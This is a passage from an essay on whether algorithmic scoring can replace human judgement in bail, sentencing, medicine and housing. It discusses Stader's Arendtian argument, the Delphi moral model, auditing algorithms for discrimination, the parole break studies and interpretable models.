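But people generalise from past cases too. A judge who thinks a steady job will keep a defendant out of trouble learned this from other defendants, or from hearsay about them. A statistical model does not simply look up what happened to identical people either. Durham's custody tool used 34 features. Even if each could take only two values, there would be 2³⁴ possible combinations, or about 17 billion. The builders had 104,000 past custody events, so most combinations did not appear in their data. The model therefore has to treat some differences between people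 as unimportant, and so does an experienced custody officer.

A judge can hear a fact that nobody thought to include in an algorithm's fixed list of features. A defendant with three arrests may explain that he has moved away from the friends he used to offend with. The judge can ask when he moved, doubt the answer, and change the decision if the explanation holds up. Individual justice makes most sense as a claim to this kind of hearing. A court can use a score and still provide one, as long as what the defendant says can change the outcome. Whether the law should guarantee this is a separate question.

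Understood this way, the argument is strong for guilt and punishment, which should depend on what a particular person did. It is much weaker for bail or hospital triage, because those decisions depend largely on a forecast, and whoever makes the forecast has to learn from other people's cases.

### What the numbers leave out

Solove and Matsumi think that automating a decision about a person changes the decision. Facts that are easy to quantify crowd out those that aren't, and a database tends to record what people did but not why. Their example is university admissions. Ranking applicants by grades and test scores would be the most consistent method, but a university may also want unusual experience and a varied class, and it will deliberately make exceptions to get them.

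An algorithm that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending cannot settle how much weight a sentence should give to preventing reoffending, relative to other aims of punishment. Solove and Matsumi worry that arguments over the algorithm's accuracy will distract courts from that question. They also point out that the risk depends partly on the sentence, since what happens in prison and the opportunities a person finds afterwards both affect it. A judge who treats a high score as a fixed fact about the defendant may therefore choose a sentence that makes reoffending more likely.

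Algorithms can use some information that looks unquantifiable. Meehl already allowed for interviews as long as somebody coded them, and language models now accept letters, interview notes and whole case files without any coding, although they may still give a fact the wrong weight. More qualitative material does not always help people, either. In the studies that Grove and colleagues pooled, clinicians did worse relative to mechanical prediction when they had an interview.

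Automated decisions also involve value judgements. Durham's senior officers put one into their custody tool when they decided which kind of mistake was worse. With automation, somebody makes the judgement once, in advance, for everyone. This does little harm where the same trade-off suits nearly all the cases. Sentencing is different, because lawyers are often arguing about how much weight mercy or deterrence should have in the particular case, and fixing that weight years earlier would settle the question before they could argue it.

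Solove and Matsumi also defend inconsistency. They argue that bias does less harm when different people are biased in different ways than when every decision shares the same bias. This is a good argument about hiring, where a candidate whom one employer rejects unfairly can apply to another. It is weaker in court, because a defendant who comes before a prejudiced judge isn't helped by other judges being fair.

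### What discretion costs

A judge who looks at the whole person also sees that person's skin colour and clothes and hears their accent. A judge who is free to show mercy to one defendant can also withhold it from another, often without leaving a record that anyone could check. Solove and Matsumi accept that human decisions are often biased, and they quote Corbett-Davies, Goel and González-Bailón, who argued in 2017 that well-designed algorithms can reduce the problems of unaided human decisions. They reply, correctly, that an algorithm's data come from the same biased society, but this doesn't show that judges are fairer in general. It is a reason to compare a particular tool with the particular judges it would advise.

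Keeping calculation out of a decision also harms people whom a better prediction would have helped. If a bail score achieved a tenth of the largest reduction in jailing that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated, about 42 of every thousand people in jail could wait for trial at home, with no increase in crime. Someone who wants judges to decide without a score owes these people an explanation. They are easy to overlook because a judge's wrong hunch, unlike a wrong score, usually leaves no record.

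Weizenbaum compared therapy by a machine with therapy by a person, but some patients have no therapist available, so their alternative to the machine is no treatment.

It can still be reasonable to leave a decision to people. A country might keep its juries even if a formula would convict fewer innocent people, because its citizens think they should be responsible for punishment themselves. More innocent people would then go to prison, and defenders of the jury should be willing to say how many more they would accept. Weizenbaum's principle provides no way to decide that number, and the later arguments provide little help.

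### How to tell whether judgement is being displaced

*Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) uses Arendt's political thought to raise a concern about algorithms that would remain even if they were perfectly fair. For Arendt, politics depends on people meeting as equals who differ from one another, and on their ability to begin something new. She thought that judgement draws on both. Judging well involves imagining how the matter looks to other people, an ability that Arendt, following Kant, called an "enlarged mentality". The article uses the term "Arendtian practices" for encounters in which people exchange views as equals and reach a shared judgement. These also occur outside politics, for instance among the parents at a school or in a patient group that campaigns to change a health system. The article warns that algorithmic decisions could leave fewer occasions for such encounters, especially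 for less privileged people, and that citizens could lose habits that democracy needs.

The article appeared before language models came into general use, but the concern it raises applies to them too. Someone can now ask a program how a dispute over a new building looks to a tenant, a landlord and a neighbour, and read three fluent answers without meeting any of them. Those answers might help a person judge the dispute, but they might also lead a housing committee to think it can skip the public meeting, where the real tenant could have objected to the program's description of their view or proposed something nobody had thought of.

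How much is lost when calculation replaces judgement depends on how people made the decision before. The article concedes that unequal power often makes an exchange between equals hard or impossible, and power at a bail hearing is very unequal. Using a score there would displace little of what Arendt valued. A school where parents debate how to share scarce places would lose more by giving the task to an allocation program.

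It is hard to tell whether people who keep formal authority over a decision have stopped using their own judgement. Solove and Matsumi cite an experiment by Engel and Grgić-Hlača, who gave participants the warnings about COMPAS that Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires. The warnings had no significant effect on the participants' decisions. This is a reason not to rely on warnings, but it doesn't show how carefully the participants had been thinking. High agreement with a score is also weak evidence that judges have stopped thinking, since a judge who reads every file closely will often agree with a score that is often right.

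A better test would put some deliberately wrong scores into practice files. If judges follow a score that the rest of the file plainly contradicts, they have stopped judging at least that part of the case. Researchers could also compare the reasons judges write before and after a court adopts a tool, to see whether they stop mentioning facts outside the score. They could also repeat Alur and colleagues' test of emergency doctors, which found that the doctors' decisions reflected information that simple algorithms could not extract from the patients' data. If that extra information shrank after some years of automated advice, it would be good evidence that the advice was displacing judgement. Overrides that cluster in cases where the person had information the tool lacked would be evidence against displacement, as would longer hearings for difficult cases because routine ones take less time.

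Daniel Stader argues that every calculation already contains human judgements, whether or not the people using it notice them. He therefore rejects the assumption behind all of these tests, that calculation can displace judgement.

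## The case that judgement cannot be replaced, only made more or less transparent and reflected

Arendt and Weizenbaum thought that judging and calculating were entirely different activities, but they also feared that calculation was replacing judgement. In *Algorithms Don't Have a Future* (2024), the philosopher Daniel Stader asks how calculation could take judgement's place if it can't do what judgement does.

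Stader argues that algorithmic calculation can't replace human judgement, because human judgement gives every calculation its meaning and purpose. Computers only change how much of that judgement people can see and how much they think about it. He supports this with an account of judgement that begins with Kant and covers doctors, judges and politicians. He points out that the Greek word *krisis*, from the verb for judging, could mean the turning point of an illness or the verdict of a court.

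### Why a rule needs someone to apply it

In the *Analytic of Principles* section of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant distinguishes understanding rules from telling whether a case falls under one. He calls the second ability judgement and argues that no rule can supply it.

Suppose a hospital tells its doctors to admit anyone with serious bleeding. A new doctor asks what counts as serious, and the hospital adds that bleeding is serious if the patient looks unwell. The doctor now has to decide who looks unwell, and a definition of that would contain more terms to interpret. Since every rule for applying a rule must itself be applied, at some point a person has to recognise that this patient qualifies without relying on a further rule.

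Kant concluded that judgement is "a peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught". A physician, a judge or a ruler may know the rules well enough to teach them and still apply them badly, because they lack talent or practice with examples. Kant called examples the "go-cart of judgment", a go-cart being a wheeled frame that helped toddlers learn to walk. He also thought examples did some harm, because people who depend on them get used to treating rules as formulas instead of principles.

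The regress shows that nobody can apply every rule by consulting another rule, but it leaves open what the last step consists of. In a person, that step presumably involves brain cells, which don't consult rules. A computer chip also carries out instructions without interpreting them, because of how engineers built it. If the hospital replaced "serious" with "haemoglobin below 10 grams per decilitre", a machine could sort the patients and the regress would never start. Somebody would still have to choose the number 10, and the machine could not determine whether it was a sensible limit for an unusual patient. But that objection concerns the choice of rule, whereas Kant's argument was about applying it. Kant's remark about practice doesn't help Stader much either, since engineers also train neural networks on examples.

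### A background that nobody can write down

Stader takes the rest of his account of judgement from Arendt and Hans-Georg Gadamer, who had both studied under Martin Heidegger. Both used "prejudice" in a much wider sense than bigotry, to mean what might be called prejudgement, a judgement that someone adopts without making it afresh.

Gadamer argued that people can understand things only against a background of tradition, which includes their language and whatever earlier generations took for granted. A judge who reads the words "reasonable force", for example, relies on a long history of people using force and arguing about it. Nobody could write this background down in full, because the words used to describe it would get their meaning from the same background. Gadamer therefore saw prejudgements as necessary for understanding, rather than as mistakes that a careful thinker could avoid.

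Arendt defined a prejudgement more narrowly, as an old judgement that once rested on experience and that people have kept without re-examining it. She thought we need prejudgements because no one can think through everything that comes up in a day. She also thought they help strangers get along, because people can share a commonplace without sharing an experience. When a prejudgement stops working, people may go back to the question it once answered and judge for themselves, or they may turn it into an ideology that explains everything and that no experience can overturn.

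Prejudgements stop working because the future is open. For Arendt, it is open because every generation brings new people into the world, and each of them can start something that nobody predicted. Judgements about human affairs are therefore always provisional. A political decision may have precedents, but no general rule guarantees its result.

Stader's position lies between Gadamer's and Arendt's. He agrees with Gadamer that nobody can become aware of the whole background, but he thinks people can question parts of it when experience or other people give them a reason to. One correction can lead to others. For example, a doctor who learned that heart attacks begin with chest pain, and then misses two that didn't, may start to question other things she has taken on trust.

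He adds that judgement always has a purpose. A doctor aims at health and a judge at justice, and neither aim is ever finished or fully defined. Each decision settles a little of what health or justice means in practice, and later doctors and judges can reinterpret that decision.

### From a dash of salt to a prejudgement

Stader defends three theses about algorithms. The first is that they make sense only within human purposes. Somebody could describe every step of the program that runs a traffic light and still not know what a traffic light is, because the description would leave out that drivers stop at red. Stader adds that computer scientists have never agreed on what an algorithm is. Some definitions include an input and an output, others don't, and Robin Hill's includes a purpose. The traffic light example supports the thesis well, but the lack of an agreed definition adds little, because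 astronomers have also disagreed about how to define a planet, and planets exist however we define them.

The next thesis is that algorithms emerge from clusters of judgements. A recipe may call for a dash of salt. A cook learns what that means from other cooks and from how the cake tastes, without needing to know the exact amount. Donald Knuth, who wrote a standard work on programming, noted that a dash is defined as less than an eighth of a teaspoon, but that this doesn't specify where to put it. The programmer of an automatic baking machine has to settle on an amount, perhaps by deciding how long the salt container stays open, and on a moment and a place above the bowl. The finished program contains the results of somebody's decisions about cakes and baking, but nothing about the cakes or the baking itself.

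Neural networks need fewer explicit instructions, but Stader argues that they also depend on judgement. People label the examples a network learns from, or decide which results to reward. Even when a program sorts unlabelled data into groups, people usually clean the data, choose the number of groups and decide what each group means.

His last thesis is that people can use the outputs of algorithms only in a prejudiced way. The baking machine can't check whether today's butter is already salted. A cook who tasted the butter would leave out the salt, but the machine adds it because the programmer decided it should. Even if the owner knows about that decision, she can't have the machine's output without the judgement built into it. She can switch to unsalted butter or stop using the machine.

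This is less of an accusation than it sounds, since everyone constantly relies on prejudgements. A family doctor who reads a cardiologist's letter also relies on judgements she hasn't made herself. But she can ring the cardiologist and ask whether he considered the patient's kidneys, and he may change his mind. A points table can't answer that question. A language model will at least produce an answer, so the contrast is less clear than it was when algorithms meant tables and decision trees.

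### Why algorithms are supposed to have no future

The title of Stader's article refers to an argument about time, which rests on a difference between ordinary words and the categories a program uses. The meaning of ordinary words can change as people apply them to new cases. Suppose a law lets "a member of the tenant's family" keep a flat when the tenant dies, and decades later a man claims the flat of his male partner. The court has to decide what "family" means now, and its decision will affect what the word means for the next claimant. A program that checks claims against a list of relationships drawn up when the law was new can only report that his isn't on it, because the program needs definite categories and can't revise them while using them.

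Stader infers from this that judgement and calculation refer to the world differently. A person judges against a background that is never complete, while in a calculation the available data count as all there is. Each run of a program is therefore complete in itself. A later run may have better data, but in Stader's view it is just another calculation in the present, and only observers would call the difference learning. His example is a social media feed that uses what people have already looked at to show them more of the same, on the assumption that they don't learn.

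The argument explains some real failures, such as spam filters that go out of date, but it goes too far in claiming that every calculation treats its data as complete. Statisticians routinely model missing data, as Kleinberg and colleagues did for defendants whom judges had jailed, and engineers can design a program to pass on to a person any case unlike those in its training data. Stader could answer that people chose these precautions too. That is true, but it supports only the weaker claim that people decide how a calculation handles gaps in its data, and doesn't show that calculation cannot account for them.

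A further problem is that some decisions, like timing the goalkeeper, don't need an open future.

### What the planners misjudged

Stader uses his account to correct Arendt, who wrote that the planners of the Vietnam War calculated when they should have judged. He replies that they did judge, but wrongly, when they took their calculations to capture everything important about the war.

This view has the advantage of keeping the blame on people. Officials cannot blame the formula for a decision, because an official decided that the formula was good enough to use. The view also gives users a definite question to ask about any score: is it adequate for the purpose at hand?

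But the correction assumes that the planners considered whether their figures were adequate. Perhaps the question never occurred to them, and they took the adequacy of their methods for granted. They would then have relied on a prejudgement where they should have made a judgement, which is close to Arendt's complaint.

### What a user needs to know

Stader argues that people can't use an algorithm's output without prejudgement, but they can use it with or without reflection. Reflected use means knowing the human choices and the data behind an output, and being ready to question them. A custody officer in Durham who knows that the force's tool errs on the side of caution can take that into account when it rates a borderline suspect as high risk. An officer who sees only the words "high risk" can only accept or ignore the forecast.

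Stader therefore wants makers to disclose fully what they assumed, how they turned a human problem into data and which data they selected. He doesn't ask them to explain the mechanism, because tracing the numbers through a network's layers would show what caused an output but not how to interpret it. He also accepts that people can't fully explain their own judgements, so demanding complete explanations would hold machines to a standard that people don't meet either.

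Stader also thinks good results are not enough. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that we should ask whether an algorithm's results serve their purpose and worry less about its inner workings. Stader replies that if he looked only at results, he couldn't question the assumptions behind them. He has a point, because a bail score might pass every test of how well it predicts rearrest, and a judge still couldn't learn from those tests that rearrest was the wrong thing to predict.

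Still, sensible choices can produce a bad program, and a user needs to know about that too. Stader's own test case is an example.

### Delphi and the tyrant

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, is a program that answers moral questions. As Jiang, Hwang and colleagues explain in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), they built it by further training a language model on 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations, collected from online crowdworkers. They wanted the program to pick up patterns from these examples because general moral rules are easy to state but hard to apply in context, which is also Kant's point.

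Some of Delphi's answers were impressive. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On examples outside its training data, its answers matched the crowdworkers' 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time.

Stader asked Delphi whether he could kill a tyrant, and it answered that this was wrong. When he capitalised "Tyrant", it answered that this was okay. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called it reasonable to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, okay to spend $15 million and wasteful to spend $15 billion. Visitors also got it to produce racist and pro-genocidal answers. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes before asking anything.

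Stader treats the capital letter as a technicality and focuses on the project's assumptions. Delphi's makers assumed that moral opinions follow common rules that a large enough collection would reveal. They described the project as purely descriptive, yet they called the answers that matched their data "correct". The crowdworkers judged imaginary situations, knowing that somebody would see their answers, so we may learn little from the collection about what they would do in real ones. Stader also argues that Delphi's answers rest on data and statistics rather than on reasons of the kind a judgement has. He concludes that Delphi is only a tool whose data concern moral topics, not an ethical tool.

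Most of these objections are sound, but Stader is wrong to say that there was no information about the crowdworkers. An appendix to the paper gives the demographics for three of the source collections. One of these was the work of 137 people, of whom 89 percent identified as white and 94 percent had lived in the United States for at least ten years. The peer-reviewed version by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, shows that this collection supplied about 1.5 million of the 1.7 million judgements. The demographics would have greatly strengthened Stader's case, but the makers put them at the very end of a long paper, where Stader missed them and an ordinary visitor to the website had little chance of finding them.

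In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues more frankly describe Delphi as predicting the judgements of American participants, mainly educated and white, and concede that they could not avoid some value-laden choices. They also compare Delphi with the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in many people's moral judgements, roughly as Delphi does. Rawls later decided that ethics must "work from both ends", so that principles of justice can also overrule opinions that most people share. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi alone works only from people's judgements.

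The capital T deserves more attention than Stader gives it. Presumably nobody at the institute decided that capital letters matter morally, so a complete list of the makers' choices would not have revealed the problem, and neither would the figure of 92.8 percent. Somebody had to type in both versions of the question to find it. Reflected use depends on that kind of testing, which belongs to transparency of performance, at least as much as on knowing what the makers assumed.

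After reflecting on Delphi, Stader concludes that its answers have nothing to do with our lives, though he finds the program useful for understanding AI tools. But a defendant whose judge has just read a risk score can't dismiss it the way a visitor to a website can dismiss an answer and close the page.

### Judgements that nobody made

In *Algorithms Don’t Have A Past* (2024), a commentary on Stader's article, Lindia accepts that calculation doesn't replace judgement but doubts that transparency can ever be complete. Delphi's programmers never gave it a verdict on killing tyrants, and its answer depends partly on their choices and partly on the huge number of judgements in the data. Lindia calls the programmers' prejudgements structural, because they set the conditions for the calculation, and those in the data exemplary, because they serve as examples of the judgement the user is asking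 for.

A program trained on human judgements can return a verdict that nobody gave. Suppose crowdworkers rate lying at −2, lying to protect a friend at +1 and stealing at −3. A simple model could learn that protecting a friend adds 3 points. It would then rate stealing to protect a friend at 0, neither good nor bad, although no one had rated it and all the workers might have condemned it.

Publishing all the data would not solve the problem. A person who spent ten seconds on each of Delphi's 1.7 million examples would need about 590 eight-hour days to read them, and would still not know how the network had combined them. Lindia argues that reflected use should be developed further because complete transparency is impossible. Users can keep asking what the programmers assumed and whose judgements are in the data, without expecting to answer either question fully.

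This is a good reply to anyone who wants full transparency, but users rarely need full transparency. Somebody in Lagos who learns that most of Delphi's examples came from 137 people, nearly all long-term residents of the United States, already knows the most useful thing about Delphi.

The reply is also stronger for some systems than for others. Delphi's data consist of opinions. A program that predicts which patients will die learns from actual deaths, though people still chose which patients and measurements to record. Rearrest data fall in between, because they depend both on what people did and on where the police were looking.

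### Influence before the decision

Like Stader and Lindia, the philosopher Anthony Longo draws on Arendt and rejects the view that algorithms eliminate human judgement. Stader and Lindia focus on what happens when somebody receives an output, while Longo's *Algorithmically mediated judgment* (2025) examines algorithms that influence people who may not think they have received one. Longo argues that algorithms mediate judgement by helping to form the relations between people and the world in which judgements arise. His case study is TikTok videos on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The platform's algorithm amplifies some of these videos, and they become part of how people understand themselves and how the public talks about the condition.

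This matters to medicine even if no doctor ever opens the app. A woman who has watched dozens of clips that present losing one's keys as a sign of ADHD might tell her doctor that she has had the condition since childhood. The doctor makes the diagnosis using only her own judgement, but a ranking algorithm has influenced what the patient tells her. The kind of disclosure Stader asks for wouldn't help the doctor much, because she doesn't know that an algorithm was involved.

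The same videos might also help a woman whose doctors had overlooked her ADHD for years. Longo describes the role of algorithms as both productive and disruptive. A case study can show that such influence exists, but not how common it is or how often it leads to a wrong diagnosis. Mediation also doesn't rule out replacement, because one algorithm can influence how patients describe their symptoms while another decides, with no person involved, which of them get an appointment.

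### The clerk who takes over

Stader's central inference is that calculation cannot replace judgement because it depends on judgement. But someone can replace a person who makes judgements while still depending on the judgement of others. For example, a council might provide emergency housing for people who are "vulnerable". The council decides what the scheme is for, and a clerk named Joan reads each application and decides who qualifies. When Joan retires, Peter replaces her, even though he couldn't do the job without the council's decision about the scheme's purpose.

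A few years later the council replaces Peter with a program that awards points for age, illness and children and sends the letters automatically. The program depends on human judgement even more than Peter did, because somebody had to choose the points. But nobody now decides whether a particular applicant is vulnerable. The people who chose the points were judging kinds of applicant, some years in advance, and never saw this applicant's letter. A program can therefore depend on human purposes and still replace human judgement in practice.

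Calculation differs in nature from judgement, but this doesn't prevent it from replacing judgement either, as the speed camera example showed. A substitute only has to produce a result that people accept in place of the old one.

Stader could reply that when the council accepts every output without looking, it still relies on a human prejudgement, since he usually says that algorithms depend on human judgement or prejudice. But he also describes prejudice as "a substitute for the active act" of connecting a particular case with something general. By that description, the council has put a substitute in the place of Joan's judgement, which is what Arendt and Weizenbaum were worried about. Stader also warns that opaque algorithms threaten to impoverish people's capacity for reflecting judgement. He seems to disagree with the older critics more about whether to call this replacement than about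 what is happening.

As a claim about practice, the thesis that judgement can't be replaced is false. Alur and colleagues considered one policy under which doctors would no longer have judged the cases of most patients with bleeding. The thesis holds only as a claim about responsibility. If a hospital adopted such a policy, its managers would have judged that the formula was good enough, and they would have to answer for that. Patients could reasonably ask who made this judgement and whether anyone had thought about people like them.

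The thesis is more defensible if it means that calculation cannot do the same kind of thing as judgement. The council's program calculates points without regard to the purpose of the word "vulnerable". If a flood leaves healthy, childless adults homeless, it will give them few points, whereas Joan could have asked whether the scheme was meant for people like them.

However, Stader's argument doesn't rule out that some calculation could do this. A program gets its purposes from people, but Peter also got his from the council, and judges, on Stader's account, get theirs from a tradition. Stader therefore also has to claim that people can question the purposes they inherit and calculations can't. A points table obviously can't, but the claim is more open to dispute for language models, which work with the ambiguous language that Stader thought calculation had to exclude.

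### What would count against the thesis

Suppose a housing program did stop at the flood victims' applications and argued well that the points no longer served the scheme's purpose. Stader could say that the argument has meaning only for the people who read it, and that the program's builders had made such a response possible. He could say the same about anything any program did, so no observation of a machine could refute the broadest form of his thesis. That form follows from his definition of judgement as the act of a being that lives within a tradition and faces an open future.

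This kind of thesis is legitimate in philosophy, and the definition draws attention to something that talk of "automated judgement" hides. But because the thesis is compatible with everything a machine might do, a hospital can't use it to predict how patients will fare if it adopts one. Nor should the thesis comfort someone whose application the program has just rejected.

Parts of Stader's position can be tested. If transparency about a tool's design choices leads to reflected use, doctors who know its target variable, data and threshold should be better at spotting its mistakes. Researchers could give this information to some doctors, a record of the tool's errors to others and neither to the rest, then compare how often each group rejects scores that are plainly wrong. The COMPAS warnings failed in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment, which is discouraging, but a warning contains less than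 a full account of the makers' choices, so Stader could fairly ask for a better test.

If the argument from time is right, people should cope better than programs when the world changes in ways that no past data reflect, such as when a new disease appears. Researchers could test this by comparing the two before and after such a change. If programs retrained every month adapted as quickly as experienced clerks and doctors, it would hardly matter in practice that the programs had no future in Stader's sense.

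Joan's decisions would be hard to include in a comparison of transparency. The council could print its program's points on a single page, and anyone could object to them. Joan could have explained some of her decisions if asked, but on Stader's own account of prejudgement she could never have written down everything they rested on.

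## The case that algorithms can be inspected more fully than people

An applicant for emergency housing might think that a council officer turned her down because of her foreign surname. She can ask the officer, who will probably deny it and may well believe the denial. If a program had made the decision, anyone with access to it could run the same application under a different name in a minute, but nobody can repeat the officer's decision with only the name changed.

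*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) builds a general argument on this difference. It deals with American discrimination law, where discrimination is often hard to prove. An employer who hires few women may be prejudiced, may have set a requirement that fewer women meet, or may have had few qualified women apply. To tell these apart, a court has to learn which rule the employer used and why, but the employer may lie or not know.

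Kleinberg and colleagues concede that algorithms are opaque in one sense, because in general nobody can work out what a program will do from its code without running it. But they say a court can examine what the builders put into the program and experiment with what comes out, "two activities that are impossible with humans".

The argument depends on separating the training program, which learns from past cases, from the scoring program it produces. Once the builders have chosen the target, the inputs, the data and the training procedure, the weights follow from the data, unless someone tampers with them. Prejudice can therefore enter in only a few places, each of which can leave a record. For example, a firm that chose punctuality as its target may say it has always valued punctuality, but that claim will be hard to defend if years of its performance reviews never mention it.

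### An audit, step by step

In an invented example, a county uses a program to predict which defendants will miss a court date. An auditor wants to know whether the program treats defendants from the north and south of the city fairly.

She first obtains the target variable, the inputs, the training data and the threshold. The target is whether a person misses any hearing, even by a day. The county says it is worried about people who flee, so she already has a reason to doubt the target. This kind of fault can be serious. Auditors of an American hospital score found that it predicted patients' costs instead of their illness.

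Next she reruns the program on past cases to check that it reproduces the scores the judges received. She trains her own model on the same data with the same target, and if hers predicts much better, the builders either did poor work or interfered with the result. She can also run the training program on made-up data in which southerners are the more reliable group. If the resulting score still rates them as riskier, the training procedure is biased against them.

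She then changes one input and keeps the rest the same. A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests and a southern postcode gets a risk of 40 percent. With a northern postcode, the risk is 31 percent, so the southern postcode adds nine points.

This test can miss discrimination. If the program never receives a defendant's race, changing the race in the file will have no effect, even if the program uses the postcode as a stand-in for it. The test can also raise a false alarm. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm whose managers give useful ratings to salesmen but the lowest possible rating to every saleswoman. Unless the program receives each person's sex, it has to count a low rating against anyone. With that information, it can learn to ignore the women's ratings, which makes its predictions depend on sex but also makes them fairer.

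To compare errors across groups, the auditor looks at released defendants who attended every hearing. The program had rated 30 percent of those from the south and 20 percent of those from the north as high risk. She retrains it to predict who misses a hearing and fails to come back within a week, and sets the threshold so that it flags as many people in total as before. Among the same defendants, it now flags 26 percent of those from the south and 22 percent of those from the north. Changing the target cut the gap from ten points to four, perhaps because buses from the south are unreliable and people who miss one turn up the next morning. The remaining gap may come from the inputs, the data or a real difference between the groups. She can't check any of this for defendants who stayed in jail, since they had no chance to miss a hearing.

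Finally, she reports her findings, the county adopts the new target, and she tests the new version on cases its builders have not seen. Netflix took the same precaution in a public competition to improve its predictions. It gave the teams one set of data and judged them on another, which it kept secret because a team that could see it might have tried one model after another until one happened to fit.

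### What people know about their own reasons

If the council had kept records, an auditor could compare Joan's errors across groups. But the auditor could not have Joan decide a past case afresh, with the same facts or with one changed, and would have to ask Joan for her reasons instead.

Kleinberg and colleagues cite a classic experiment on how far to trust people's explanations of their own actions. In the 1960s, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people were less likely to help a stranger in need when more people were around. They then asked their subjects, in every way they could think of, why they had not helped. The subjects kept insisting that the presence of others had made no difference.

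Some of them may have been right. If 70 of every 100 people help when alone, 40 help in company, and company never makes anyone more helpful, then 60 fail to help in company and 30 of those would have done nothing anyway. The other 30 would have helped if they had been alone, so they are wrong to say that company made no difference. We can't tell from what any of the 60 says which group that person belongs to.

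The most famous example from the courts concerns parole in Israel. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, recorded when judges took their snack and lunch breaks, which divided the day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, and returned to about 65 percent after the break. The data covered 1,112 hearings before eight judges, according to Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice*.

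The pattern is evidence that breaks affected the decisions only if the order of cases had nothing to do with their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, questioned whether the order was unrelated after collecting another 227 decisions and interviewing lawyers and a parole judge. They argued that prisoners with a lawyer were more likely to appear soon after a break. If judges released 65 percent of prisoners with lawyers and 20 percent of those without, hearing the prisoners with lawyers first would make the release rate fall steeply even if the judges never tired.

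In 2016, Glöckner suggested that judges might be planning their sessions. If granting parole takes longer than refusing it, a judge who wants to finish on time may put off the longer cases, so the last few rulings before lunch will mostly be refusals.

Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, collected new data on 804 rulings in the same setting. The chance of parole fell from 60 percent to around 30 percent over a session, whereas in the original study it fell to less than 10 percent. The decline remained after they accounted for whether a prisoner had a lawyer and how experienced the lawyer was. They found little sign that judges were aiming for a certain session length, and they report that judges received each file just before ruling on it and knew nothing about the next one. Officials also told them that the prison service set the order of cases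 at random.

The effect is probably real but much smaller than in the famous version. Some caution is still needed because two of the four researchers also worked on the original study, the paper is preliminary, and they had no transcripts of the hearings. Nobody has shown that hunger is the cause. Meier and colleagues mention tiredness and mood as other possible causes and don't claim to know which is responsible.

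Whatever the cause, lawyers, parole board members and court clerks who answered a survey did not know that a prisoner's place in the queue affected the ruling. A points table can't have this fault, because it gives the same file the same score at nine in the morning and just before lunch. Anyone who suspected a more complicated program of it could run every file both early and late in the queue and compare the results.

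### Auditing people from outside

The parole studies also count against a strong version of the argument, because researchers found the pattern without any judge's help. People's decisions can be audited in bulk if somebody keeps good records.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, present a method that works for both kinds of decision. They apply it to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers could frisk anyone they believed was carrying a weapon, and had to fill in a form after every stop. They frisked 44 percent of the white people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people. They found a weapon in only 1.7 percent of frisks.

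The usual test for bias compares people who are alike in everything on the form. This shrinks the gap to 3 or 4 points, but it treats every reason an officer wrote down as a good one. For instance, officers could tick "furtive movements", which was correlated with race but was a poor predictor of weapons. Jung and colleagues instead used stops from the first two years to estimate each person's risk of carrying a weapon, then compared people with the same estimated risk in stops from the next two years. Among them, officers were about 15 points more likely to frisk Black and Hispanic people than white people. This gap is larger than the raw one because the white people they stopped were, on average, more likely to be armed.

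An officer may have noticed a bulge and not recorded it, and no one knows what the people who weren't frisked were carrying. The researchers calculated how far such gaps could distort the result. They found that the disparities remained large even if the estimated risks were wrong by an average of half the overall rate at which frisks found weapons. The first problem, at least, is easier for an auditor with full access to a program, because she can see exactly what information the program had.

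The choice of statistical test can matter as much as the data. One popular test compares how often searches of different groups succeed, since a lower rate for one group may mean the police are searching its members on weaker grounds. But the rates can differ even when officers apply the same threshold to everyone. Suppose they search anybody with at least a 10 percent chance of carrying contraband. In one group, everyone they search has a 12 percent chance, while in the other, half have a 12 percent chance and half have a 40 percent chance. Searches will succeed 12 percent of the time in the first group and 26 percent in the second.

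In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) ran the popular test on police stops in California, and it indicated discrimination against white people in a third of the state's large police agencies. They propose a stricter test, which indicates discrimination against a group only when its members are searched more often and those searches succeed less often. The stricter test gave consistent evidence of discrimination against racial minorities. An auditor of a program can still pick the wrong test, but she can run more experiments on the program to check whether the result was misleading.

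### Models simple enough to read

An auditor can test a program without understanding how it works, but a prisoner who wants to challenge his score may need to know how it was calculated. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read, such as a short points table, instead of trying to explain complicated ones after the fact.

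Many such explanations are simpler models that imitate the complicated one. If the imitation always matched the original, we could discard the original and use the imitation. If it matches nine times out of ten, then for one defendant in ten it explains a decision that the original didn't make. Even when both give the same answer, they may have reached it in different ways.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models predict worse. When the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests, many models often predict about equally well, and some are simple. The success of Burgess's tally and Dawes's equal weights fits this view. The view is less convincing for a scan, where each number is the brightness of one dot.

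Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, recommends that public bodies use readable models. The paper quotes Rudin's list of machine learning failures, which includes people wrongly denied parole and pollution models that rated heavily polluted air as safe to breathe. A readable model would help with some of these failures, because a prisoner who can see how many points each factor adds to his score can notice that a clerk has recorded an extra arrest.

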